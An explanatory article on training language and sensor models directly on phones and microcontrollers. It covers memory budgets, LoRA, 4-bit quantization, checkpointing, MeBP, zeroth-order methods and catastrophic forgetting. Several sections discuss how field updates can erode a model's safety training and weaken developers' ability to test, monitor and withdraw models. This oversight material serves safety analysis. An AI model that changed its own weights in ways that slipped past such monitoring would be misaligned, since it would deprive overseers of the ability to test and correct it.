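# Cheaper on-device learning: how deployed AI models can adapt without cloud retraining, and what that means for safety

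## What is on-device learning, and how does it differ from running a model on a device?

On-device learning means updating an AI model's weights by training it on the phone, sensor, vehicle or computer where people use it. More often, a developer trains the model in a data centre, tests it, and ships copies that don't change until the next release.

A phone might have a small language model that drafts replies to text messages. While the phone charges overnight, software on it has the model predict, word by word, several hundred messages the owner has sent. The software compares each prediction with what she wrote and adjusts the model slightly each time. By morning, the model's drafts are closer to her own style. Its weights now differ from the ones the developer tested and from those on every other phone. Her messages never left the device, and unless the phone reports back, the developer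 does not know what changed. This is an example of a field update, meaning any change made to a model's weights on a device after release. The base model is the model as its developer shipped it.

For ordinary phone owners, a language model that learns on the phone is still hypothetical. In *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026) trained a model of 3 billion parameters on an iPhone 17 Pro, but they note that the models on today's phones "ship with identical weights to every user" and do not learn from the messages and emails on the same phone. Their own training runs required the app to stay open with the display on, because iOS on their device cut off a background task's access to the graphics processor within seconds of the app leaving the screen. Android is less strict about background work.

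Phones run models all day. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives roughly 4 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, as the limit for flagship phones from Samsung, Google and Motorola. Apple designed a model of about 3 billion parameters to run on the iPhone 15 Pro. A newer Apple model, described in *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, has 20 billion parameters but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time.

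### Weights, inference and training

A language model is a very long list of numbers and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input. Nearly all of these numbers are weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a neural network. "Parameters" is a slightly wider term for everything the model learns in training, but the two terms are interchangeable for counting memory. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a row of numbers and passes the rows through a stack of layers that multiply them by weights. It then outputs a probability for every possible next token.

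Running that calculation to get an output is called inference. Inference reads the weights but doesn't change them, no matter how many requests the model handles.

Training starts with the same calculation, then adjusts the weights. Suppose the owner once wrote "see you at eight", and the model, given "see you at", assigned "eight" a probability of 5 per cent. The training software converts that probability into a number called the loss, which is higher when the correct word got a lower probability. It then computes each weight's gradient, which is how much the loss would change if that weight were slightly larger. To reduce the loss, the software slightly lowers weights with positive gradients and raises those with negative ones. The standard way to compute all the gradients at once is backpropagation, which works backwards from the loss through the model's layers.

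Backpropagation requires the model's activations, the intermediate results of its calculation. For example, if a connection multiplies an incoming activation x by a weight w to give y = wx, the gradient of w is the gradient of y times x, so it can't be calculated without x. During inference, the phone can discard most activations once the next layer has used them, though it keeps a cache to avoid reprocessing earlier tokens. During training, it must keep each activation until the backward pass reaches the layer that used it, or recompute it.

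The last ingredient is the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes. Gradients from one message are a noisy guide, so common optimizers keep a memory of earlier ones. Adam, a widely used example, keeps running averages of each gradient and of its square, which comes to two numbers per trained parameter, as *On the Duality between Gradient Transformations and Adapters* (2025) sets out. These numbers are the optimizer state. If m is the average gradient and v the average square, Adam changes a weight at each step (leaving aside a correction for the first few) by

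−η · m / (√v + ε)

where η is a chosen step size and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A weight whose gradients keep pointing the same way moves steadily. Where they keep changing sign, m stays near zero and the weight hardly moves.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) complain in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* that writers use the term for updating every parameter, updating only some layers, and training a small add-on. The memory figures below are for full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter.

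### Why training needs more memory

A parameter stored at 16 bits takes 2 bytes, so the weights of a 3-billion-parameter model take 6 GB. For inference that is most of the bill. Full fine-tuning adds a gradient and two optimizer values for every parameter. With all of them at 16 bits, the accounting that *Scalable Parameter and Memory Efficient Pretraining for LLM* (2025) uses, the sum is

3 billion × (2 + 2 + 2 + 2) bytes = 24 GB

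before a single activation.

That estimate is low because many training setups keep some values at 32 bits, since rounding to 16 bits can erase small updates. *MegaTrain* (2026) counts the two optimizer values at 4 bytes each, for a total of at least 12 bytes per parameter. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) adds a 32-bit copy of the weights, which brings the total to 16. For 3 billion parameters, the three conventions give the following totals.

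| Stored during full fine-tuning (GB) | Everything at 16 bits | Optimizer values at 32 bits | Optimizer values and a weight copy at 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Gradients | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Optimizer values | 12 | 24 | 24 |
| Second copy of the weights | none | none | 12 |
| Total before activations | 24 | 36 | 48 |

The iPhone that Geyko and colleagues used has 12 GB of memory, and iOS shut their app down when it approached 6 GB. Inference fits under such a limit because phones store the weights in fewer bits, a technique called quantization. At 4 bits, or half a byte, 3 billion weights take about 1.5 GB, plus a little for scaling factors. But quantizing the weights doesn't reduce the memory needed for the other rows of the table. Even in the column that uses the least memory, gradients and optimizer values would take 18 GB.

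Activations come on top, and their size depends on the training examples as well as the model. For a model built like Meta's Llama, *Scalable Parameter and Memory Efficient Pretraining for LLM* gives the number of activation values as approximately

b · l · (5sh + 2s²a + 4sk)

Here b is the number of examples the software processes together (a batch), l the number of layers, s the length of each example in tokens, h the width of the model, a the number of attention heads, and k the width of a wider stage inside each layer. The s² appears because attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, compares every token with every other.

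For a 7-billion-parameter model training on one example of 2,048 tokens, the same work estimates 13 GB of weights, 13 GB of gradients, 26 GB of optimizer values and 24 GB of activations, a total of about 76 GB. (These are binary gigabytes, about 7 per cent larger than the decimal ones above.) With 512 tokens, the formula gives about 3 GB of activations instead of 24. *A Survey of Large Language Models* gives 16 GB of activations for a model of the same dimensions and 2,048 tokens, and the true amount depends on which values the software stores and which it recalculates.

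Batch size affects memory use in the same way. *A Primer on Matrix Subspace Optimization* (2026) notes that optimizer values take up much of the memory when batches are small, while activations can take up nearly all of it when batches are large. A phone learning from one person's messages can process them one at a time, which keeps the batch size at 1. But the gradients and optimizer values in full fine-tuning take up the same amount of memory at any batch size.

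### Five ways a deployed system can change

A phone assistant may behave differently from one week to the next without any training having taken place on the phone. Bengio and colleagues distinguish an AI model from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other parts such as a chat interface, content filters and web access. For example, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system. Either can change after release. Afdideh and colleagues list 48 techniques for adapting a trained model, sorted by criteria including what changes, what data the change needs and how long it lasts. Five routes to change matter most for a device in someone's hands.

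The familiar route is a new version from the developer. Apple, for instance, delivers new on-device models with its operating system updates. This route doesn't require data from users' devices. 9to5Mac (2026) reported that Apple said it had trained its latest models without user data or interactions. Developers can also use such data, however, and three months later Miller (2026), in *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data*, described a setting that lets users choose to contribute it.

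A developer can also ship an adapter, a small set of added weights trained while the base model stays frozen. Apple's 2025 software tools let outside app developers do this, according to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models Tech Report 2025* (2025). Apple also adds adapters to the image model on its servers for particular photo-editing features. Everyone who installs the same release gets the same adapter, so the developer can test it before shipping it.

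The phone that trains at night is an example of training on one device for one user. Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *MobileFineTuner*, built a health assistant for a university campus that takes a similar approach. The phone fine-tunes a language model on its owner's records of sleep, heart rate, walking distance and screen time, and the raw records stay on the phone. The result may well also be an adapter, as it was for Geyko and colleagues. The term "adapter" describes which weights the software trains, regardless of who trains them or where.

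In federated learning, many devices train one shared model. Each device computes an update from its own data and sends it to a server, which combines the updates. The raw data stay on the device, but Geyko and colleagues cite research in which attackers reconstructed private data from the gradients that devices sent.

Finally, a system can change while its weights stay fixed. The developer may rewrite the standing instructions in the prompt, the text that the model receives with each request. The assistant may save a note that its user is vegetarian, or use retrieval, which finds relevant stored records and adds them to the prompt. Siri in iOS 27 can draw on a user's messages and emails to answer questions, as Ahmed (2026) describes in *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually See?* Giving a model access to personal data is therefore different from training it on that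 data. Deleting a stored note keeps it out of later prompts, but deleting a message after the model has trained on it leaves the changed weights in place.

| Change | Where training happens | What data leave the device | Do weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version from the developer | Developer's data centre | None, unless users share some | Yes, in every updated copy |
| Developer-made adapter | Developer's computers | None, unless users share some | Base weights stay; the adapter adds new ones |
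| Training on one device for one user | That device | None | Yes, on that device only |
| Federated learning | Many devices, with a server combining the results | Updates computed from the data, while raw data stay | Yes, in the shared model |
| Prompts, memory or retrieval | Nowhere | None if the model runs on the device; the prompt and any records in it if the model runs on a server | No |

One product can use several of these together. For example, in their iPhone runs, Geyko and colleagues trained an adapter on examples that contained up to four records retrieved from the user's past.

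### Safety training

Developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage, the model learns from an enormous body of material, much of it from the internet. Bengio and colleagues use "base model" for the product of this stage alone, but here the term refers to the shipped model. Post-training, which includes safety training, then shapes how the model responds to people.

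Safety training is how a developer gets a model to refuse harmful requests and otherwise behave acceptably. It uses the same methods as other post-training. A developer may fine-tune the model on written examples, such as a request for help poisoning someone paired with a refusal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's outputs, and training rewards the kind they prefer and penalizes the kind they reject. Developers typically alternate between training and testing until a version meets their specification, then ship that version.

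All of this works by adjusting weights. A model's refusals depend on the same weights it uses to write an email or summarize a web page, so the developer has no separate set of refusal weights to lock. A content filter is a separate component that checks what goes into the model or comes out of it, so training the model's weights doesn't change the filter. An adapter leaves the base weights frozen, but the phone calculates every answer from the base weights and the adapter together, so the adapter can change refusals along with anything else the model writes. Safety degradation is a measured rise in harmful or unacceptable outputs after fine-tuning.

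## Why should a deployed model keep learning, when it could stay fixed or look things up?

Updating a model on the device can change anything it does, including what it refuses to do, so a developer needs a good reason to allow it. The usual reason is that the data on the device differs from the data the developer trained the model on. *What changes after deployment?* (Pavan, Pezzarossa and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 70 works on learning in microcontrollers, the small chips inside sensors and wearables. It excludes cases where nothing changes after release, because a developer could get the same gains more reliably by collecting more labelled data and retraining.

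A deployed model may face a one-time change, such as a user picking her own wake word for a speaker, or a continuing one, such as a pressure sensor's readings drifting as the sensor ages and the temperature varies. A headset that turns brain signals into commands may have to learn new commands while keeping the old ones. Users also differ, and most of the practical projects in the survey adapted a model to one person's speech, movements, heartbeat or muscle signals.

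Developers may be unable to collect such data for central retraining, because people may not want to upload recordings of their brain signals or the inside of their homes, and some sensors have no network connection. *Predictive Coding-based Deep Neural Network Fine-tuning for Computationally Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2025) favours training on the device for reasons of privacy, communication and cost, and notes that a small model adapted to one location can match a larger general one. *Energy-Aware Deep Learning on Resource-Constrained Hardware* (2025) reports that, in real-world tests, fine-tuning commonly beats training one model to cope with every location.

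### A camera that retrains itself

Nadalini, Rusci and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-modal On-Device Learning for Monocular Depth Estimation on Ultra-low-power MCUs*, built a sensor small enough for a palm-sized drone. Its 107,000-parameter model estimates the distance to each point in a camera image. After initial training on computer-generated scenes, the model had an error of 4.9 metres in a real laboratory (a root mean square, which gives large errors extra weight).

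The device also carries a low-resolution depth sensor, which normally stays off because it draws about 300 milliwatts, compared with the camera's 80. In a new place, the device turns this sensor on for 3.4 minutes and records 3,035 images together with measured distances. It then trains one block of the model on them for 14.4 minutes. The whole routine used 205 joules. The error on other images from the same laboratory fell to 0.6 metres, compared with 2 metres for always predicting the average distance for each point.

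The result is less impressive on a stricter measure. The share of points where the estimated depth was within a factor of 1.25 of the measured depth rose only from 17 to 27.4 per cent. The model had learned the scale of the room much better than the shapes of the objects in it, partly because the depth sensor's labels were noisy.

The device also needs a rule for when to retrain. Nadalini and colleagues suggest occasionally switching on the depth sensor and retraining when that share drops below 28.6 per cent, a threshold they derived from other datasets. In their own laboratory, the newly trained model would still fall below this threshold, so the device would immediately start training again.

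### Is a fixed model the safer choice?

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to earn more. Developers usually freeze the policy at release. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that the system should instead keep learning if a reward signal still arrives after release and the world is too complex for it to have found the best policy beforehand. They call these conditions measurable deployment.

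They give four reasons why such a world keeps changing for the system:

- Its own actions change its surroundings. When the ride-hailing company Lyft assigns a driver to a rider, that driver is no longer nearby for the next one.
- The surroundings change for other reasons, such as wear, seasons and markets.
- People change the goal, for example when a regulator adds a safety rule.
- Situations arise that were absent from training, including rare disasters.

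Commercial examples of continued learning include Lyft's matching system and Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor's developers take one and a half to two hours to release a new version and collect data on which suggestions programmers accept. Cursor Tab came to show 21 per cent fewer suggestions, with a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. Lyft's system added more than $30 million in yearly revenue. Each company runs one shared system, so it can compare versions and replace a bad one. These cases support frequent updating, but they provide little evidence about thousands of devices that each learn separately.

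Behdin and colleagues also ran a small simulation in which a program had to swing a hinged rod upright and hold it there, with or without rust gradually stiffening the joint. One version kept learning for 250,000 steps, and every 30,000 steps they froze a copy of its policy for comparison. Without rust, the later frozen copies did as well as the learner. With rust, the copies got worse because they had never learned to apply the larger forces they now needed, while the learner stayed close to the best possible performance. The researchers add that tuning the learning rate might narrow the gap.

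From this they conclude that a fixed policy is no safe default, because it either degrades dangerously or needs human intervention, which carries risks of its own. The depth camera shows that they are right about degradation, but their conclusion leaves out much of what makes a fixed model useful for safety. Nobody can test a language model on every possible input, but a developer can test a fixed one for as long as necessary, and the results apply to every copy. If one copy fails, engineers can reproduce the failure and withdraw that version everywhere. With on-device learning, as Pavan and colleagues point out, the model that will run does not exist yet during testing. Developers can only test the learning procedure on data that imitate what the model will encounter later.

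Human intervention is slow and expensive, but it gives someone a chance to notice a mistake before it spreads. Behdin and colleagues themselves advise companies to monitor a learning system constantly and to keep a fallback policy ready in case it misbehaves. The fallback is useful only if someone has tested it and it has not changed since.

The reward signal is another weak point, and the paper limits its claim to signals that people can trust. A broken sensor gives a fixed model bad inputs only until someone repairs it, but a model that trains on those readings may still be wrong after the repair. On a phone, when the owner accepts a draft, it shows that she liked it, but the draft may still be false or harmful.

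The argument for continual learning is strongest where conditions change faster than a developer can release new versions, feedback is reliable, and a single error does little harm. Code suggestions fit well. For riskier uses, the paper would have to show that a learning system is safer than a fixed one that people monitor and withdraw when it degrades, but it does not compare the two.

### Changing the records before the weights

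*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) takes nearly the opposite position for language models. The name stands for risk-adjusted deployment efficiency, a score for the value a whole system delivers minus its costs, including the expected cost of failures. People expect an assistant to remember a preference tomorrow, follow a changed company policy next week, and keep the abilities it had last month. The paper argues that changing the weights is the wrong way to meet all of these demands.

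New information should go first into a searchable store or a memory outside the model, because an operator can correct or remove a record there without retraining anything. The operator then watches how the system uses the information and trains only stable patterns into the weights. These updates should be infrequent and checked with regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to make sure nothing has broken. The memory also needs rules about who may write to it, how long records stay and how to delete them.

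For each update to the system, Abbas and colleagues propose a simple measure of drift:

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

Here x is a request, and g_t(x) is the type of outcome version t produces for it, such as answering, declining to answer, passing the request to a person or authorizing an action. If 30 of 1,000 test requests get a different type of outcome after an update, D is 0.03, and someone should look at those 30. D doesn't count a correct answer that becomes a wrong one, since both are answers, so the paper pairs it with tests of correctness.

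*RADE* is a conceptual paper without experiments, but recent tests support its advice about facts. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026), language models made quick weight updates while reading a long document, then answered questions with only the last 2,000 tokens in view. The updates recovered none of the accuracy lost by hiding the rest of the document. Training a 27-billion-parameter model on four worked legal examples didn't help either, with accuracy at 73 per cent before and 72 per cent after. These training runs were very short, so longer ones might do better. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained models on twenty facts in sequence and found that varied examples of a fact worked better than repeating it word for word, whereas a memory needs only one record of the fact.

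Retrieval also has limits. It can't help the depth camera, whose model takes an image and has no prompt to put a record in. A stored note can't teach a wristband to recognize its owner's muscle signals, either. In a language model, retrieval supplies information but doesn't improve the model's skill at using it. The prompt has limited room, and the search may miss the right record. Abbas and colleagues warn that an outdated document or a record an attacker planted can produce a wrong answer that looks well supported. A writing style spread over hundreds of messages may be easier to capture in weights than in a few retrieved examples, but developers would need to measure whether a personal adapter helps enough to justify the resources it uses.

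### How new training erases old abilities

Even a useful update can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on something new. A model with only two weights can show how this happens. Suppose training on task A ended with θ₁ = 2 and θ₂ = 1, and task A depends mostly on θ₁. The device now trains on task B, whose loss is 4(θ₁ + θ₂ − 4)², so any two weights that add up to 4 solve it.

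1. The software calculates the loss on task B alone. The weights add up to 3, so the loss is 4.
2. It computes the gradients. Both are −8, because raising either weight would help equally.
3. Plain gradient descent raises both weights by the same amount until they reach 2.5 and 1.5, where task B's loss is zero.
4. Task A gets worse because θ₁ has moved. The training data contained no examples of task A, so no gradient pushed θ₁ back.

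Raising only θ₂, from 1 to 2, would also have solved task B and avoided the damage. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues point out in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) that large networks have many weight settings that perform equally well, so the new task probably has a solution close to the old task's solution. The two classic remedies, replay and elastic weight consolidation, help training find it.

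### Replay

Replay mixes old examples into the new training data. In the two-weight model, moving θ₁ would raise the loss on task A's examples, and the gradients from those examples would push θ₁ back.

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) measured the effect in a language model that learned six sets of sentences one after another. After the five later updates, the model kept 19.3 per cent of its recall of the first set. When half of the training material for each update came from earlier sets, it kept 84.8 per cent. But all the earlier sentences had to share that half, so the model trained on each one less often as their number grew. It repeated each about twelve times while learning the second set, when there were 500 earlier sentences, and only about twice while learning the sixth, when there were 2,500.

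Storage also grows with the number of tasks, unless the device discards examples. Text takes up little room. At 4 bytes per token, 1,000 examples of 512 tokens need about 2 MB. Images are harder to fit on a small chip. One of the depth camera's shrunken images takes 6.9 kB, so a microcontroller with 512 kB of working memory could hold about 74 of them and nothing else. In the survey by Pavan and colleagues, every system that had to add new abilities while keeping old ones used a buffer of stored examples. Most ran on more powerful chips, and some compressed the examples. Stored examples are also a privacy risk, since a phone must keep copies of messages that its owner may want to delete.

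### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced, stores no examples once it has measured how much each weight matters. Instead, it adds a penalty to the new task's loss:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) · Σ F_i(θ_i − θ_i*)²

- L_B(θ) is the loss on the new task alone.
- θ_i is the current value of weight number i, and θ_i* is its value at the end of the old task.
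- F_i is the importance of that weight to the old task.
- λ (lambda) sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one.
- Σ means that the penalty adds up the terms for all the weights.

The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back toward its old value, and it is stiffer for more important weights. To find F_i, the software runs old examples through the model, computes how strongly the log of the output's probability responds to weight i, squares that gradient, and averages over the examples. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) found that a sample of just 200 images was enough for one set of image-recognition models. Calculating exact values takes more computation as the number of possible outputs grows, according to *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021). This is a drawback for a language model, which chooses among many thousands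 of tokens.

In the two-weight example, let F₁ = 8, F₂ = 1 and λ = 1. Ordinary training ended at 2.5 and 1.5, where the penalty would be

½ · [8 · (0.5)² + 1 · (0.5)²] = 1.125

With the penalty included, the lowest total loss is at θ₁ = 2.1 and θ₂ = 1.8. The less important weight now makes most of the change. The penalty there is

½ · [8 · (0.1)² + 1 · (0.8)²] = 0.36

and task B's loss is 4 · (3.9 − 4)² = 0.04. The model does slightly worse on task B, and the estimated damage to task A falls by about two thirds.

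Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested elastic weight consolidation on handwritten digits, creating each new task by shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way. With ordinary training, the network forgot earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to all weights equally protected the first task but kept the network from learning the second properly. With elastic weight consolidation, it learned both. They also trained a system on sets of ten Atari games, with a maximum score of 1 per game. With ordinary training, its total score stayed below 1 because it never learned to play more than one game. With elastic weight consolidation, it learned several. These networks were much smaller than today's language models.

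The method needs two extra numbers for each weight, F_i and θ_i*. A full table of how weights matter jointly would need an entry for every pair, but *Continual Learning* (2020) notes that the usual approximation keeps only one importance value per weight. The penalties for several old tasks can be merged into one, so storage doesn't have to grow with each task. Still, at 16 bits each, the two numbers take 12 GB for a 3-billion-parameter model, on top of the other memory that training needs, compared with 40 MB for an adapter with 10 million weights.

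*Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, rates replay as needing a lot of storage and penalty methods as needing little. The order is reversed on a phone that fine-tunes every weight on short texts, where replay needs 2 MB for the 1,000 examples above and a penalty method needs 12 GB.

Both remedies also depend on having examples of what the model should keep. A phone has its owner's messages but not the developer's training data. The developer could ship a sample for replay, or calculate the importance values in advance and ship those, but either would protect only the abilities that the examples cover. *CapTrack* (2026) found that most earlier studies of forgetting were similarly limited, testing only a small fraction of the abilities that matter in real use. A model could therefore score well on old facts after an update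 and still have lost some of its safety training.

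## How is training made to fit on a small device?

Full fine-tuning of a 3-billion-parameter model needs at least 24 GB of memory, not counting activations, and iOS shuts an app down at about 6 GB. To fit within that limit, engineers first eliminate most of the gradients and optimizer values, then shrink the weights, then the activations. Saving memory this way usually makes training slower and sometimes makes the model less accurate.

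### LoRA: training a small addition

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, removes almost all the gradients and optimizer values. The training software leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the layer now multiplies its input by

W + BA

If W has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, it holds 4,194,304 weights. At rank 8, B has 2,048 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 2,048 columns. Their product, BA, has the same shape as W, but B and A together hold only 32,768 numbers, 0.78 per cent as many as W. Training updates only those numbers. The drawback is that BA can change W only in combinations of eight patterns, whereas full fine-tuning can change every weight independently.

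A starts with random values and B with zeros, so BA is zero and the model initially behaves exactly like the base model. If both started at zero, neither would ever change, because each matrix's gradient is a product that includes the other matrix.

If a model has 36 layers and the software adapts two such matrices in each, the adapter has about 2.4 million weights. At 16 bits each, its gradients and optimizer values take 14 MB, compared with 18 GB for full fine-tuning of a 3-billion-parameter model.

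The computation shrinks much less. The phone still has to run each example forwards through the whole model to get the loss. It also has to work backwards through the frozen weights. To find out how an adapter in layer 5 should change, the software must know how layer 5's output affects the loss, and that effect passes through every later layer. For a layer that computes y = Wx, training normally needs three multiplications of about equal size:

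- W times x, for the output
- Wᵀ times the gradient of y, for the gradient of the input (Wᵀ is W with rows and columns swapped)
- the gradient of y times xᵀ, for the gradient of W itself

LoRA makes only the last of these unnecessary, so Geyko and colleagues estimate that it cuts the arithmetic by about a third. In their iPhone measurements, the frozen model took about 96 per cent of each training step.

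LoRA doesn't reduce the memory needed for activations. *MobiLLM* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the memory used to fine-tune OPT-1.3B, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, on batches of 16 examples of 256 tokens each. LoRA cut the optimizer's share from 7.5 GB to 0.07 GB, but activations rose from 10.9 GB to 12 GB because the adapter adds its own. Total memory therefore fell only from 20.9 GB to 14.6 GB. Average accuracy on a set of language tests fell from 83.6 to 83 per cent.

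The number of trained weights is a poor guide to how much memory training needs. *Activation-Efficient Fine-Tuning via Sequence-Compressed Low-Rank Subspaces* (Tenison, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) compares LoRA with IA3, which trains about one forty-fifth as many weights. On reasoning tasks with a 1-billion-parameter model, IA3 needed slightly more memory than LoRA (19.8 GB versus 19.1 GB).

### Quantization: 4-bit weights with shared scales

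The frozen weights of a 3-billion-parameter model still take 6 GB at 16 bits each. LoRA training never changes them, so the software can round them coarsely without erasing small updates. The adapter, which is updated, stays at higher precision.

Four bits can represent only 16 values, the codes 0 to 15. Weights in different parts of a model cover different ranges, so the software divides them into small groups and gives each group its own scale s and offset β. It then reconstructs a weight from its code q as

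w ≈ s · q + β

Suppose the weights in one group run from −0.30 to 0.45. An offset of −0.30 and a scale of 0.05 spread the 16 codes evenly over that range. A weight of 0.11 gets code 8, which the software later converts back to 0.10. One unusually large weight would increase the scale and make the rounding coarser for the whole group, which is a reason to keep groups small.

Geyko and colleagues used groups of 64 weights. If the scale and offset take 16 bits each, a group takes 64 × 4 + 32 = 288 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight. The 3 billion weights then take about 1.7 GB.

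Shared scales cause a problem that appears only in training. In the forward pass, each output is a sum over whole groups of weights that share a scale, so the software can add 64 products and then apply the scale once. The backward pass reads the matrix in the other direction, where each weight in a sum has a different scale, so it needs a separate routine to run fast. MLX, Apple's machine learning library, contained such a routine, but nothing called it and it gave wrong results. After Geyko and colleagues repaired it, the backward pass ran 1.65 to 2.13 times as fast. In August 2026, they checked ten other software packages and found a comparable routine only in ExecuTorch.

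Rounding can also make the gradients inaccurate. In *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared the adapter's gradients in Qwen3.5-4B with those from a 32-bit calculation. The model mixes attention layers with recurrent layers, which carry a running summary from token to token. With 8-bit weights the difference was 18.8 per cent of the gradient's size, and with 4-bit weights it was 98 per cent, which left almost nothing useful. Keeping the recurrent layers at 16 bits and the rest at 8 reduced the difference to 9.6 per cent. The researchers think this helps because a rounding error in a recurrent layer enters the running summary and affects every later token.

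Geyko and colleagues, by contrast, trained a model without such layers at 4 bits and got useful adapters. Weights precise enough for inference may not be precise enough for training.

### Gradient checkpointing: recomputing activations

With small adapters and 4-bit weights, activations become the main obstacle to fitting training in memory. Gradient checkpointing stores only a few of them, usually the input to each block of the model (one layer, in most cases). When the backward pass reaches a block, the software runs that block forwards again to recover the missing activations, uses them and then discards them. The gradients are the same, but the phone does almost every forward calculation twice.

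Geyko and colleagues measured how checkpointing affects memory use and speed when training SmolLM3-3B on an iPhone 17 Pro. Without checkpointing, training used 2.3 GB of memory for a 32-token example and 4.7 GB for 256 tokens, and iOS killed the app at 512 tokens. With a checkpoint at every block, training used 2.4 GB for 256 tokens and 4.1 GB for 1,024. Checkpointing reduced training speed by 15 to 23%.

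Checkpoints can also be further apart. If the model has L blocks and the software stores one checkpoint for every K of them, peak memory is

M(K) = a · L/K + b · K + c

The first term is for the stored checkpoints and the second for the activations of the group that the software is currently recomputing. The constant c covers everything else, including the weights. For 1,024 tokens, the researchers estimated a at 8.1 MB, b at 282 MB and c at 3.61 GB. With 36 blocks, a checkpoint at every block gives

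8.1 × 36 + 282 × 1 + 3,610 ≈ 4,180 MB

Training with checkpoints nine blocks apart would need about 6,180 MB of memory, and iOS killed the app at that spacing. Storing a checkpoint for every block is the best choice because a checkpoint is much smaller than a block's internal activations.

### MeBP: keeping one block in memory at a time

In these runs the compressed weights stayed in memory throughout, but a phone doesn't need all of them at once because it computes one block at a time. *Memory-Efficient Backpropagation for Fine-Tuning LLMs on Resource-Constrained Mobile Devices* (Song and Tang, 2025) describes MeBP, an Apple method that uses this fact to train an adapter in less memory than the model's weights take up.

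The developer first compresses the frozen weights to 4 bits, splits the model into blocks and prepares a forward and a backward program for each. The phone then proceeds as follows:

1. The app memory-maps the compressed weights. They stay in a file on the phone's storage, and the operating system brings a part into memory only when the app reads it.
2. For the forward pass, the app loads the first block's weights, decompresses them and runs the training example through the block. It saves the block's output as a checkpoint, also in a memory-mapped file, then moves on to the next block.
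3. After the last block and the loss, the app goes through the blocks in reverse. For each one, it loads and decompresses the weights again, reads the checkpoint and recomputes the block's activations.
4. The backward program produces the gradient for the block's adapter weights and the gradient for the block's input. The app keeps the former and passes the latter to the preceding block, then deletes the checkpoint.
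5. When it reaches the first block, the optimizer has a gradient for every adapter weight and updates the adapter.

For Qwen2.5 3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, one training step on a single 256-token example took 18.0 seconds on an iPhone 15 Pro Max and used at most 662 MB of memory. The 4-bit weights alone would take about 1.5 GB if they were all in memory. The saving matters most for training in the background, because phone operating systems allow background apps less memory than the app on screen.

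Decompressing the weights takes up 32 to 43 per cent of forward-pass time and 13 to 24 per cent of backward-pass time, depending on the model. Longer examples also need more memory and time. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, going from 128 to 1,024 tokens raised memory use from 405 to 994 MB and the time per step from 6.9 to 34.4 seconds.

The final layer needs the most memory because it produces a score for every possible next token at every position. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a 256-token example requires 38 million scores. Song and Tang suggest that short messages and brief emails are the most suitable training data. Zheng and colleagues reduced memory use in their own system by calculating scores only at the positions where the model has to learn an answer.

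### Zeroth-order training: no backward pass

Zeroth-order training avoids backpropagation altogether. It changes the weights slightly, checks whether the loss goes up or down, and uses the result to estimate a gradient. The best-known version for language models is MeZO, from 2023. Its estimate is

g = [L(θ + εz) − L(θ − εz)] / (2ε) · z

Here θ is the list of trainable weights, L is the loss, z is a list of random numbers of the same length as θ, and ε is a small constant. The phone does two forward passes, one with the weights moved a little along z and one with them moved the opposite way. If the first pass has the higher loss, the optimizer moves the weights against z. Otherwise, it moves them along z.

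The phone can discard each layer's activations as soon as the next layer has used them, as in ordinary inference. Instead of storing z, it can keep the seed of its random number generator and regenerate the same numbers when it needs them.

The two-weight model from the discussion of forgetting shows the weakness. Its weights are 2 and 1, its loss is 4(θ₁ + θ₂ − 4)², and its true gradient is (−8, −8). Let z be (1, −0.5) and ε be 0.1. The two forward passes give losses of 3.61 and 4.41, so the estimate is

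(3.61 − 4.41) / 0.2 · (1, −0.5) = (−4, 2)

A small step against this estimate reduces the loss overall, because θ₁ rises, which reduces the loss, and moves twice as far as θ₂, which falls and increases it. Averaged over many random choices of z, the estimates approach the true gradient. But each pair of passes measures the slope in only one direction, and an adapter has millions of parameters.

In *PocketLLM*, Peng, Fu and Wang (2024) gave an early demonstration of training on a phone. They used MeZO to train OPT-1.3B on an OPPO Reno 6, which took 6.5 GB of memory and about 1,800 seconds per step. They ran ten steps, enough to show that training was possible but not that it improved the model.

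Song and Tang wrote a much leaner version of MeZO to compare with MeBP on the same iPhone, again with one 256-token example per step.

| Model | MeZO, seconds per step | MeBP, seconds per step | MeZO, peak MB | MeBP, peak MB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2.7 | 3.9 | 319 | 320 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5.5 | 9.1 | 452 | 460 |
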